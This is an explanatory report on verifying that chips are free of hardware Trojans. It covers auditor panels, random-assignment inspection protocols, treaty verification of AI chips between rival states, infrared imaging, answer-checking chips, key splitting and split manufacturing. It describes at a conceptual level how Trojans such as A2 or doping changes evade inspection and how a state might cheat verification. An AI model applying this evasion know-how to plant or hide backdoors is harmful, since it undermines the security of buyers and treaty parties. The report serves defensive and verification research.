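Adding auditors cannot bring the risk below g, the chance of a failure they all share. If half of the failures are shared, a second auditor nearly halves the risk and a third barely lowers it further. A buyer who already has two auditors would do better to replace one with a laboratory that uses a different imaging method than to hire a third of the same kind.

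The shared part is easy to underestimate. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone to handle, and some changes to a chip are presumably hard for every laboratory to detect. In the carbon study, four auditors approved an offset project that had received up to 30 times the credits it deserved.

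Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 on three questions: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor and the audited system share components that could fail together, and whether anyone being audited could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. The scheme is meant for AI systems, but it is useful for chips too. An auditor whom the buyer appoints and pays would score well on the first question, but the overall grade would still be low if that auditor read only the foundry's logs on the foundry's computers.

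Adding auditors also increases false alarms. If each wrongly rejects 2% of genuine batches and one rejection is enough to stop a delivery, three independent auditors will stop about 6% of genuine batches. A hostile auditor could also block a competitor's chips on purpose. The buyer needs a way to settle disagreements, usually by letting someone inspect again.

### The Flashbots protocol

Flashbots combines several of these ideas in a protocol for chips that vouch for the software they run, each identified by its public key. The protocol has four steps:

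1. **Registration.** The seller enters every chip's public key in a public register. Would-be inspectors also register, perhaps with a deposit they can lose or the approval of an oversight committee, and so do buyers.
2. **Random assignment to inspectors.** A secure source of random numbers decides which inspector receives which chip. If there are too many chips to inspect, it also selects the sample.
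3. **Inspection and rechecks.** Inspectors publish signed reports. If one reports a Trojan or a defect, a second inspector examines the same chip. Some of the chips that passed also go back to step 2, which discourages inspectors from passing chips without looking.
4. **Random assignment to buyers.** The remaining chips go to registered buyers at random, so that nobody can prepare an altered chip for one particular customer.

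Someone who later relies on one of these chips can check its signature against the public register of inspected chips.

Assigning inspectors at random is the main protection against collusion. Suppose 10% of inspectors collude with the seller, honest inspectors recognise every altered chip, and a fifth of the passed chips are inspected again. If the seller could choose the inspector, an altered chip would nearly always pass the first inspection. With random assignment, each altered chip has only about an 8% chance of reaching a buyer. Without rechecks the chance would be 10%, so rechecks are useful mainly for exposing bad inspectors, not for catching more chips.

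The buyer still has to trust others, but the protocol spreads that trust more widely. The buyer relies on the random numbers, on the committee if there is one, and on enough of the inspectors being honest. Flashbots recommends drawing inspectors from different countries and from universities, charities and companies, which should make them less likely to fail for the same reason. Flashbots leaves open how to resolve disputes. Assigning chips to buyers at random helps little when a chip is made for a single customer, such as a defence ministry, although the ministry could assign chips at random among its own systems.

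The larger difficulty is that the protocol assumes that inspection leaves the chip intact and its tamper protection in place. If someone has to add that protection after the inspection, a second inspector can check the protection but can no longer see what is underneath.

Destructive inspection is even harder to check, because a chip that fails can't go to a second inspector in its original state. Only pictures remain, and a picture of transistors doesn't show the chip's public key, so a corrupt inspector could publish pictures of a genuine chip in place of an altered one. An inspector who wanted to frame the manufacturer could pass off pictures of an altered chip as the genuine one, and the manufacturer would have no intact chip to prove its innocence.

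Flashbots considers having microscopes sign their own images, but the signature would be only as trustworthy as the microscope, which is the same problem Thompson described. It also suggests that if only one designer and one foundry had the layout, a picture of a Trojan in that layout would point to them. But an inspector who compares a chip with its layout also has the layout and might use it to fake a convincing picture. Flashbots says it has not investigated in depth how hard that would be.

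A more practical option may be to have inspectors from several organisations present when someone opens the chip. The chip could first sign a fresh message with its secret key, and the inspectors could then keep the chip in sight until each had photographed it. This would tie the photographs to one registered chip unless all the inspectors lied or someone had copied the key, but the buyer would still receive a different chip from the one inspected.

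## Could rival states verify AI chips by inspecting each other's production?

If the United States and China agreed to limit how large an AI model either could train, each would need to know what many thousands of AI chips in the other's data centres were computing. That information would have to come from the chips or from monitoring devices attached to them, and each country would often have to rely on hardware that its rival had designed, made or operated. Data centre operators would worry that a foreign monitoring device was stealing secrets, while inspectors would worry that a local one was giving false readings.

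As of December 2026, rival states have no agreement to inspect each other's AI chip production, so there are detailed proposals but no practical experience. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American think tank RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) plan for a government that has enlisted its chip designers, factories and cloud companies in a joint deception. An auditor can normally compare a factory's records with those of a separate mask shop, which is one of an ordinary customer's main protections, but the two sets will agree if the same ministry dictated both.

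Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally learn of a changed mask, because software enforces approvals and several layers of management must sign off. A government could order them all to cooperate, but any of them might later reveal the change, so the paper also recommends protected whistleblowing and interviews with staff.

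### Could the AI chips report on themselves?

Many AI chips already have secure boot, which is supposed to let them run only approved system software. With suitable software, such a chip could keep a signed record of its computations, which would give inspectors very direct evidence of what it had done.

Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products. Some products have become more secure, though. Breaking secure boot on iPhones was common in the early to mid-2010s, but by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones whose owners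 had not updated them for several years.

Replacing flawed chips would also be expensive. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A state that relied on its rival's chips would have to consider deliberate flaws as well as these accidental ones, as China did when it accused Nvidia over the H20.

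### What a full check would involve

For hardware from a supplier that the inspectors don't trust, Baker and colleagues outline four steps:

1. The designer discloses the design, either publicly or in a way that protects trade secrets.
2. Inspectors confirm that the finished chips match the design. They can oversee manufacture, delayer and photograph a random sample, or do both.
3. Experts search the design for vulnerabilities and backdoors.
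4. If they find a problem, the parties repair it, stop using the hardware or fall back on another method of verification.

Disclosure is difficult because a computer that compared secret files without revealing them would itself need trustworthy chips. The inspecting side could avoid this by using hardware from a designer and foundry it already trusts, and the paper suggests that the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme may offer such hardware. But Coleman's panel found that the programme assumes the integrity of its chips without verifying it. Baker and colleagues also observe that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs, which may limit the harm from disclosing them. This would not limit the harm to a foundry whose manufacturing recipes are still secret.

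Delayering is slow, but Baker and colleagues propose three ways to speed it up. For a chip with 100 layers, a laboratory could take 100 copies, stop at a different depth in each, and photograph all 100 surfaces at the same time. It could also divide each surface among several electron beams; some mask-writing machines use 260,000. Finally, it could examine only one part of the chip, such as the root of trust.

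As a rough estimate, photographing one layer of a 1-square-millimetre root of trust would take about 37 hours at the speed of the 28-nanometre trial by Puschner and colleagues. One microscope would need about five months to photograph 100 layers. A hundred microscopes working on a hundred copies could finish in less than two days, not counting preparation. Leading AI chips have much smaller features and would take longer.

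However, the 100 pictures would come from 100 different chips, which makes an attack on selected chips hard to detect. Suppose 1% of a large batch contains a change that is visible in only one layer. The laboratory has a 1% chance of using an altered chip for that layer, so it would destroy 100 chips and learn about as much as if it had photographed every layer of one. Photographing every layer of all 100 chips would raise the chance of seeing the change to about 63%. The difference hardly matters when the change is in the production mask, because every chip then contains it.

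Examining only the root of trust also leaves the rest of the chip unchecked. Baker and colleagues warn that a sound root of trust could be a decoy that doesn't control the chip, so inspectors would at least have to trace its connections to the other parts.

### Matching the picture to the source code

Between rivals, matching a chip to its layout is not enough, because the designer is also under suspicion. Inspectors also need to check the layout against the RTL, the source code that people can read and review. Baker and colleagues list determining whether a scanned layout matches its source code as an open research problem.

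In one approach, software recovers a netlist from the photographs, and the inspectors must then show that this netlist does what the RTL describes. Chip designers routinely make a similar comparison, but their files usually contain names that link parts of the netlist to the source code. A scan yields only unnamed gates, possibly billions of them. The inspectors must also rule out analogue additions such as the A2 Trojan.

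The other approach is for inspectors to rerun the design software on the RTL and check whether it produces the same layout. This resembles the attempt to rebuild Huawei's software from its source code, and it could fail for similar reasons. The design software may give a different result each time, and a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, according to an Amazon Web Services figure that Baker and colleagues quote. Inspectors would also have to trust the design software.

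Even after a perfect match, somebody still has to check the RTL for backdoors. Formal verification can help by using software to prove that a design has a stated property, for example that its root of trust never signs a record for unapproved software. In 2025 Baker and colleagues called the method labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex hardware, but thought that AI could make it cheaper. AI systems have since become far better at writing proofs that a computer can check, so labour is probably a smaller obstacle now. However, they can't speed up the physical work of polishing a chip, and a proof covers only the properties that somebody specified.

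### Counting chips is easier than clearing them

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more favourable assessment of factory visits. The report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It rates the feasibility of inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs as "high", with less than a year of preparation. Inspectors would use cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews. They would have few sites to cover, because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips.

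MIRI and RAND are largely rating different tasks, so they disagree less than it seems. MIRI's "high" rating is for checking that a fab has the capacity it claims, makes and ships nothing without authorisation, and includes agreed features in its chips. MIRI treats the search for backdoors as a separate task, in which a small group of experts from each country would evaluate the designs and examine a few randomly selected chips. It also estimates that AI chips with better security would take at least two years to develop, partly because the parties would have to convince each other that nobody had planted a backdoor.

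| What inspectors want to establish | What they could do | How a determined state might still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips a fab makes | Watch the gates, count wafers and audit the inventory | Make chips at a site it has not declared |
| That the chips contain an agreed feature | Test samples, for instance by trying to start them with unapproved software | Include the feature along with a secret way around it |
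| That the chips contain no backdoor | Review the RTL, match it to the layout and photograph random samples | Use a weakness that reviewers overlook or a change that microscopes don't show |

Inspectors can also tolerate small counting errors. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, so losing track of a single wafer, with about 60 large processors, would make little difference. But overlooking one backdoor in a design could compromise every chip made from it.

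Even counting chips requires governments to let inspectors in. MIRI's report assumes strong political support for an agreement, which is a big assumption. Most leading AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as Chinese territory. Chinese inspectors there could also learn about manufacturing methods that the United States has spent years trying to keep from China.

### A small chip that both sides can examine

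Rivals could monitor an AI chip by attaching a much simpler chip, instead of verifying the entire AI chip. This is the idea behind flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip in a protective enclosure, check the AI chip's work against agreed rules, and sign a certificate that doesn't reveal the work. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a series on the technology, suggest publishing the processor's design so that outsiders can analyse it and compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. They also suggest using an FPGA, whose regular structure might make irregularities easier to spot.

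Publishing a hardware design may not be enough to reassure a rival state. In *Part III* of the series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) mention speculation that the NSA deliberately put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards. Anyone could read those standards, but a reader can't easily tell whether an odd choice had an innocent reason. Aarne and Petrie therefore think suspicious states may insist on designing the hardware together from the start and justifying each choice in detail.

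States that can't work together could each supply a guarantee processor built to the same specification. The device would accept a result only if both processors produced it, so a Trojan in one could not falsify the result on its own. Either side could still stop the other's AI chips by making its processor disagree. Three processors with majority voting would make this harder, although Petrie and Aarne still see some risk of sabotage. Both sides would also have to trust the enclosure and the part that compares the outputs. One suggestion is to nest several enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

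Aarne and Petrie would also surround production with safeguards, in addition to testing one finished device in every 1,000:

- Where feasible, machines in the fab would make only the agreed design unless a representative of an international body authorised another.
- Each major bloc would keep someone on site.
- An organisation other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, at a randomly chosen facility.
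- Customers would receive devices at random, as in the Flashbots protocol.
- Intelligence agencies and others would regularly try to compromise the process, with a reward for success.

Aarne and Petrie expect that even an imperfect version of this would leave attackers with easier targets than the factory. That is plausible for a simple chip made on an older process, which a laboratory can photograph well. But they would like the guarantee processor to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip, and a processor powerful enough to do that will be harder to inspect.

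Time is another problem. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 mechanisms and found that those most needed to verify treaties were also the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that features built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough.

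Ansari argues that tampering only needs to leave evidence that inspectors can find, so the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies the same standard to nuclear sites. It is a sensible way to protect a sound device once it is in use, but it doesn't help if the device left the factory with a backdoor.

### What arms control has to offer

Nuclear arms-control researchers have worked on a smaller version of this problem for three decades. A radiation detector can help an inspector confirm that a container holds a genuine warhead, but its detailed measurements would reveal secrets about the weapon. Researchers have therefore tried to build a computer that reads the detector and shows the inspector only "yes" or "no". The host country must be sure that the computer reveals nothing else, and the inspector must be sure that the host has not rigged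 the answer.

One solution is to build the device together, as Britain and Norway did in a joint research project. Another is for the host to provide several identical devices, from which the inspector randomly picks one for the measurement and others to take away and dismantle. If the host rigged only one device, the inspector would be unlikely to choose it for the measurement, and if the host rigged them all, the inspector would take away rigged devices to examine. This method would suit data-centre monitoring devices well, provided that the inspector could recognise a rigged one.

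The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser instead looked for a chip that nobody would have had a reason to tamper with. They built a measuring device around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers such as the Apple II. When factories made these chips, nobody could have known that one might someday be used to check a warhead. The 6502 also has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. An inspector would still have to make sure that the chip was old and not a new one with an old label.

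There is no equivalent for AI, because no chip from the 1970s can do the work. Even monitoring is far beyond the 6502, which typically ran at about a million clock cycles a second. Baker and colleagues estimate that a device on a server's network connection would have to handle about 100 gigabytes a second.

MIRI's working paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* reports that researchers in the nuclear field failed to build mutually trusted electronics for anything beyond extremely simple custom chips. It quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

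Counting what left a factory went better. The START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union provided for continuous monitoring at missile production plants, where inspectors at the gate could check what came out without having to trust the electronics inside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites the treaty as a precedent for jointly monitoring the entrances of data centres.

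### Doing without a mutually trusted chip

MIRI's working paper recommends that researchers largely stop trying to make complex processors that two rivals can both trust. In its design, each side trusts only chips made and assembled in its own country and distrusts all others, even after inspection. The paper supports this by citing doping Trojans, which it describes as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The experiment by Sugawara and colleagues shows that this is too pessimistic, but nobody has demonstrated that inspectors could find such changes across a whole modern processor.

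The design works roughly as follows:

1. The inspectors attach a simple device, called a network tap, to the cables of a group of AI servers. It computes hashes of the traffic and sends only these to the inspectors.
2. An optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends. The host computes the same hashes and can confirm that the tap is leaking nothing else.
3. The host keeps the traffic itself. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the host must produce the matching data.
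4. The data go to an isolated room inside the data centre, which contains at least three computer systems. The host trusts one, the inspectors trust another and a third party trusts the last. Each repeats the claimed computation and checks whether it followed the rules.
5. If the systems agree, a very short result leaves the room, with a copy for each side. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

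The host sees everything the inspectors' computer sends, so a Trojan in that computer can't easily smuggle out secrets. If a Trojan in the host's computer tried to make a forbidden computation pass, the other systems would produce different results. Both sides need to trust only parts that contain no logic, such as splitters, one-way optical links and enclosures. The simplest splitter is made of fused glass fibres, which an inspector can check with a microscope.

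A malicious computer could still leak small amounts of information, either one bit by deliberately disagreeing or more through the timing of its messages. To limit these leaks, the paper proposes that the host receive each message and resend it at a pace the host chooses, and that both sides agree on how many disagreements to tolerate before suspecting an attack.

The design could use AI chips that data centres already own. It is meant to be installed within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. But the paper is a working draft, and nobody has tested the complete system against a capable attacker. The system also needs guards, cameras and sensors, because a hidden cable could bypass the taps.

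Each side also needs a source of chips it trusts, and the Pentagon's experience shows that this is difficult even for the United States. It is easier here than for AI chips, because the most security-critical parts are simple enough for an older domestic fab to make. Fast, untrusted processors could do the heavy computing. They would receive the inputs but not the host's claimed result, so a compromised processor couldn't copy the expected answer.

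Network taps cover only the data centres where inspectors have installed them, so a state could still train a forbidden model on undeclared chips. To prevent this, inspectors would have to track AI chips from the fab to the data centre. Baker and colleagues propose doing so by checking the locations and owners of random samples. Factory inspection would therefore still be needed, but mainly to count chips, which is the part rivals could most plausibly manage.

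The taps also offer only limited protection to a country whose data centres run on its rival's AI chips. Strict control of the network could block a remote command to shut the chips down, but it could not stop a hidden circuit from shutting them down on a fixed date.

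## Can a buyer gain assurance without relying on an auditor?

The monitoring system described at the end of the previous section runs the same computation on several untrusted chips and compares the results. Similar ideas can help a single buyer rely less on auditors, and sometimes on the factory too. The buyer can photograph a working chip, use a trusted chip to check the answers of a faster, untrusted one, split a secret among chips from several makers, or split a chip's manufacture between two factories.

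### Looking through the back of a chip

Silicon blocks visible light but lets through infrared light with wavelengths longer than about 1,000 nanometres. Huang (2023) used this to develop IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ), a way to photograph a chip without damaging it or removing it from its circuit board. The owner shines infrared light on the back of the chip and photographs it with a slightly modified ordinary digital camera. The pictures show the layer of metal closest to the transistors. The package must leave the back of the chip bare, and polishing that surface to a mirror finish makes the pictures clearer.

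Huang built a machine that photographs each square millimetre in seconds and a whole chip in minutes. According to his 2024 post on bunnie studios, most owners would use a cheaper, more awkward setup and compare their pictures with reference images from the few people who have such machines. Owners would have to trust the people who made the reference images, unless the designer had published a layout they could use instead.

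The wavelength of the light limits the detail to about a micrometre. On a 130-nanometre chip, Huang could make out individual logic gates and thought he could realistically count them all. On a 22-nanometre chip, a gate may cover only a few pixels, but he could still rule out extra circuitry larger than a couple of dozen flip-flops, each of which stores one bit. The pictures show little of the wiring higher up.

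Infrared pictures are particularly good at revealing hidden memory. A designer could add a few kilobytes that software can find only by sending a secret sequence of values, without noticeably changing the chip's size or power consumption. Huang argues in bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) that even a basic home setup would reveal such a block. He was also able to count the columns in each memory block of a 22-nanometre chip, but only in pictures from a laboratory's expensive laser microscope.

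Individual memory rows were too small to see. Huang gives about even odds that an infrared picture would reveal an extra row added by someone at the fab, though he thinks it probably would at 22 nanometres. In one of the memories he describes, an extra row could store a 128-bit encryption key, which is a common length. The attacker would also need hidden circuitry to copy the key there and retrieve it later, which makes the attack harder but not impossible.

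### Making a Trojan too big to hide

Many of the Trojans described earlier are too small for this method to detect. One made from a handful of components, like A2, would fit within Huang's margin of a couple of dozen flip-flops. A doping change wouldn't show up because it leaves the metal untouched, and a replacement gate may look much like the original.

Huang therefore combines the pictures with a scan chain, which connects a chip's registers so that a tester can load a pattern of bits, run the logic and read out the result. Factories use scan chains on almost every chip to find manufacturing defects. Scan chains should also expose many swapped or stuck gates, but a Trojan can detect a test and produce the correct outputs until the test ends.

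To pass the test, the Trojan needs an unaltered copy of the logic it changed, as well as circuitry that detects the test. This extra circuitry makes it larger and more likely to show up in the picture. A designer can force it to be larger still by dividing the scan chain into segments and testing them together with patterns that can't be predicted from one another. Running the test at high speed also forces the attacker to put the unaltered copy close to the logic it imitates. At 22 nanometres, Huang wants a Trojan to need dozens of extra gates to pass the test. On the most advanced processes, the target would have to be hundreds because the pictures show less.

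Huang wrote in his 2023 paper that the two methods together could ensure correct construction at every size. In his 2024 post, he more cautiously calls the result probabilistic, because neither the pictures nor the test patterns cover everything. That caution is justified because A2 does not affect the ordinary logic until someone triggers it, so a scan test may find nothing wrong.

The owner also needs the manufacturer's cooperation, because manufacturers keep their test patterns secret and often disable the scan chain permanently before selling the chip. They disable it because an attacker could use it to read out secrets. Huang suggests letting owners run the test and then disable the chain.

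### What owners could inspect in 2026

Baochip-1x, the security chip from the opening section, has a package that leaves its back bare and polished for infrared inspection. A small circuit board with the chip costs $9.50, while Huang's earlier device, Precursor, costs about $600 because it uses an FPGA. Crowd Supply, which sells the board, acknowledges that the cheaper chip lacks one protection. Precursor's owners can compile the processor design themselves and load it into the FPGA. The foundry that makes a blank FPGA doesn't know where an owner will later put each function, so a specific function is harder to target.

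The boards left the factory on 26 June 2026, according to *Dabao Boards Are En Route & New BIO Tools!* (2026), Huang's update for buyers. WIRED reported that the chip's first major distribution would be in 27,000 badges for Defcon, a hacker conference.

Even on this chip, infrared inspection can show an owner that a circuit is there but not that it is turned off. Baochip shares its masks with Crossbar, which paid for them, so each chip also contains Crossbar's own processor and other features. Baochip says that fuses turn these off during wafer testing, which it calls standard industry practice.

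### Checking the answers instead of the chip

A buyer who can check a chip's results has less need to know how it was made. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald et al., 2016) proposes a way to do this for ASICs, which are chips designed for a particular task. A fast chip from an advanced, untrusted fab does the computation and helps to prove that the result is correct. A slow chip from a trusted fab checks the proof by sending random challenges. If the result is wrong, the fast chip has only a tiny chance of responding consistently to all of them.

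Matrix multiplication shows why checking can be much cheaper than computing. Suppose a fast chip claims that C is the product of two n-by-n matrices, A and B. The checker picks a random column of numbers, r, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr.

A buyer can check whether a fast, untrusted chip has correctly multiplied two n × n matrices, A and B, by picking a random vector r and using a trusted chip to compare A(Br) with Cr, where C is the fast chip's answer. Each test takes about 3n² multiplications, whereas computing C in the usual way takes n³. For n = 10,000, that is 300 million instead of a trillion. If the entries of r are random 0s and 1s, each test catches a wrong C at least half the time, so 40 tests with independently chosen vectors would miss it less than once in a trillion. All 40 together still take about 80 times fewer multiplications than computing C. The fast chip must not receive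 r before it delivers C, because it could then be programmed to return a wrong answer that passes.

The system that Wahby and colleagues designed, Zebra, uses a more general proof method, and producing the proof takes far more work than the computation itself. Suppose it would cost 1 unit of energy to do the whole computation on the trusted chip. If checking costs v units, the fast chip has to do a times the original work, and it is g times as energy-efficient, then the pair saves energy when

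v + a/g < 1.

For example, if v is 0.2 and a is 100, the fast chip must be more than 125 times as efficient. Flashbots estimates that the same chip is only 5 to 10 times better in power or speed at 28 nanometres than at 130. If the fast chip used a tenth of the energy and v stayed at 0.2, it could do at most eight times the original work before the savings disappeared.

Wahby and colleagues assumed a much wider gap, with a 350-nanometre trusted chip and a 7-nanometre untrusted one. They designed and simulated the chips but didn't manufacture them. On suitable versions of two tasks, a mathematical transform and a calculation used in elliptic-curve cryptography, the pair matched or beat the trusted chip working alone. The method suits large, regular computations with many steps that can run in parallel. It works better when the inputs and outputs are small compared with the computation, because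 the checker has to process all of them.

These estimates left out the resources needed to prepare data for the checker. Wahby and colleagues included them in a follow-up, *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (2017), and found that an improved system could be worthwhile with several tens of copies of the same calculation.

Checking catches wrong answers but doesn't keep data secret. The fast chip has access to its inputs, so a Trojan could leak an encryption key through the chip's power consumption while every answer passed the check. The chip could also stop working. The buyer no longer has to trust the advanced fab or the fast chip's designer to get correct answers, but still has to trust the checker. Its random-number generator is an obvious target, because a fast chip that could predict the questions could give wrong answers that pass the check. However, a 350-nanometre checker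 is much easier to inspect under a microscope than a 7-nanometre chip.

### Dividing a key among several makers

Keeping a key secret requires a different approach. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes Myst, a device that divides each key among several chips so that no chip ever holds all of it. Ideally the chips come from different makers, because the key stays secret as long as at least one of the chips sharing it is sound. Even if every chip is compromised, the attackers can't reconstruct the key unless those behind all the chips work together.

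The chips create a key as follows:

1. Each chip picks a random secret number, xᵢ, and calculates a public value, Yᵢ = xᵢ·G. Here G is a public point on an elliptic curve, and working back from Yᵢ to xᵢ is impractical.
2. Each chip sends the others a hash of its Yᵢ.
3. Once every chip has all the hashes, they exchange the Yᵢ values themselves and can check them against the hashes.
4. The sum of the Yᵢ values is the public key. The private key is the sum of the xᵢ values, which nobody ever calculates.

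The hashes stop a malicious chip from choosing its value after seeing the others. Otherwise it could pick a private key z, calculate z·G, subtract the other chips' values and announce the difference as its own. The public key would then be z·G, and the attacker would know the entire private key.

To decrypt a message, each chip does part of the calculation with its own xᵢ, and combining the parts gives the result. The chips can also sign without assembling the full key. Splitting the key this way also protects against faulty random-number generators, because the full key is unpredictable if at least one chip's number is.

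Mavroudis and colleagues built a board with 120 tamper-resistant security chips. They reported a computational overhead of less than 1% for decryption and signing, but that figure excludes the cost of the extra chips. For example, if the chips work in quorums of three and each quorum handles one shared key at a time, 120 chips can handle only 40 separate keys at full speed.

If each maker has an independent chance p of supplying a bad chip, a quorum of k chips is secure with probability

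1 − p^k.

As with panels of auditors, the probability is lower if a shared cause, such as a common supplier, can affect every maker. Mavroudis and colleagues acknowledge that buyers of ready-made chips can't easily estimate p, because they don't know enough about how the chips were made.

The buyer must still trust whoever sets up the device to choose chips from different makers and load software that isn't malicious. Someone who takes over an authorised computer can also make the quorum sign false documents, even though they can't extract the key. One malicious chip can stop its quorum from working, so the operator may want to share important keys with a second quorum.

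### Dividing one chip between two fabs

In split manufacturing, an advanced but untrusted fab makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring. A trusted fab then adds the upper wiring, which needs less advanced equipment. The first fab can still alter the chip, but because it never receives the full layout, it should have more trouble working out which of the many similar gates controls, say, access to the operating system.

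The missing connections are often easy to guess. Design software places connected gates close together to keep wires short, and the unfinished wires often point towards each other. Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri used these clues in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (2013) and recovered an average of 96% of the missing connections in a set of small test circuits. Later attacks also used clues such as signal timing and how many gates a wire can drive. An attacker who wants to insert a Trojan may need to identify only one or two wires, so even a lower success rate could be enough.

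Designers can respond by moving gates around or sending more wires through the trusted layers. One measure, called k-security, requires every protected gate to have at least k − 1 others that the first fab can't distinguish from it. If k is 8, an attacker who targets one gate has at most a one-in-eight chance of picking the right one. The attacker could alter all eight, but that makes the Trojan bigger. The extra wiring takes up space and slows the chip. Mavroudis and colleagues note that most methods of preventing Trojans become expensive at higher levels of security.

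They also write that A2 evaded split manufacturing. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because the researchers who built A2 already knew which wire to attack.

Production is also difficult, because the two fabs must handle the same size of wafer and align their layers very precisely. Neither can fully test the chip until the second has finished it, and if the chip fails, they may disagree about whose fault it is. Handing over to the trusted fab at a higher layer makes alignment easier but shows the first fab more of the chip's connections. The secrecy may also be temporary, because an attacker who obtains a finished chip can trace its wiring and alter the next batch.

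### How these approaches compare with an audit

| | Silicon matches the layout | Design has no backdoor | No copied keys | Delivered part is the one checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing audit | Indirect evidence, stronger if auditors watch production | Not covered | Covered if auditors watch key loading | Covered until the chip leaves the auditors' sight |
| Infrared inspection | Rules out large additions | Not covered, though a public design lets others look | Not covered | Covered, within the limits of the picture |
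| Checking answers | Not needed for correct answers from the fast chip, but needed for the checker | Exposes wrong answers from the fast chip but not leaks | Not covered | Needed only for the checker |
| Dividing a key | Needed for only one chip per quorum | Needed for only one chip per quorum | Covered if one chip per quorum is sound | Needed for only one chip per quorum |
| Split manufacturing | Makes targeted changes harder | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

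Checking answers comes closest to removing a trusted party, since the advanced fab has only a negligible chance of passing off a wrong answer as correct. Infrared inspection lets the owner detect large changes without an auditor, if the owner has a trustworthy reference. Myst replaces trust in one maker with the weaker assumption that several makers aren't all compromised and working together. Split manufacturing mostly shifts trust from one fab to another, and the buyer still depends on the first fab being unable to guess the missing wires.

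Infrared inspection works better if the chip generates its key after delivery. Flashbots points out that people who handled the chip earlier are then less of a threat. They can't have copied a key that didn't exist yet, although they could still have tampered with the circuit that generates it.

### Could any of this work for an AI accelerator?

Checking answers looks the most promising, because AI models rely heavily on matrix multiplication. In *Slalom* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh had an untrusted graphics processor do the multiplications for image-recognition models, while a protected area of an Intel processor checked them with random tests like the one above. This was 6 to 20 times faster than running everything in the protected area. Hiding the inputs from the graphics processor, by adding random numbers and removing their effect afterwards, reduced the speed-up to 4 to 11 times.

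Those models were small by current standards, and the buyer still had to trust Intel. The test needs exact arithmetic, whereas AI chips usually round their results, so Tramèr and Boneh first converted the numbers to a suitable form. A checker for a large modern model would also have to keep up with the huge amount of data moving through the accelerator.

At five seconds per square millimetre, infrared inspection of a large, 800-square-millimetre processor would take a little over an hour. It might reveal a missing block or a large added one, but the gates made with the most advanced processes are far too small to count this way. Split manufacturing is a poor fit for such a chip because few organisations could finish a leading-edge wafer, and most of those are the foundries the buyer was trying not to rely on.

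Myst's method works for keys because the calculations can easily be divided into parts. Running a whole AI model this way, so that no chip has access to the data, would be far slower. A data centre could still use a quorum of security chips to hold the key that signs software updates for its accelerators, so that a single compromised chip couldn't reveal the key.
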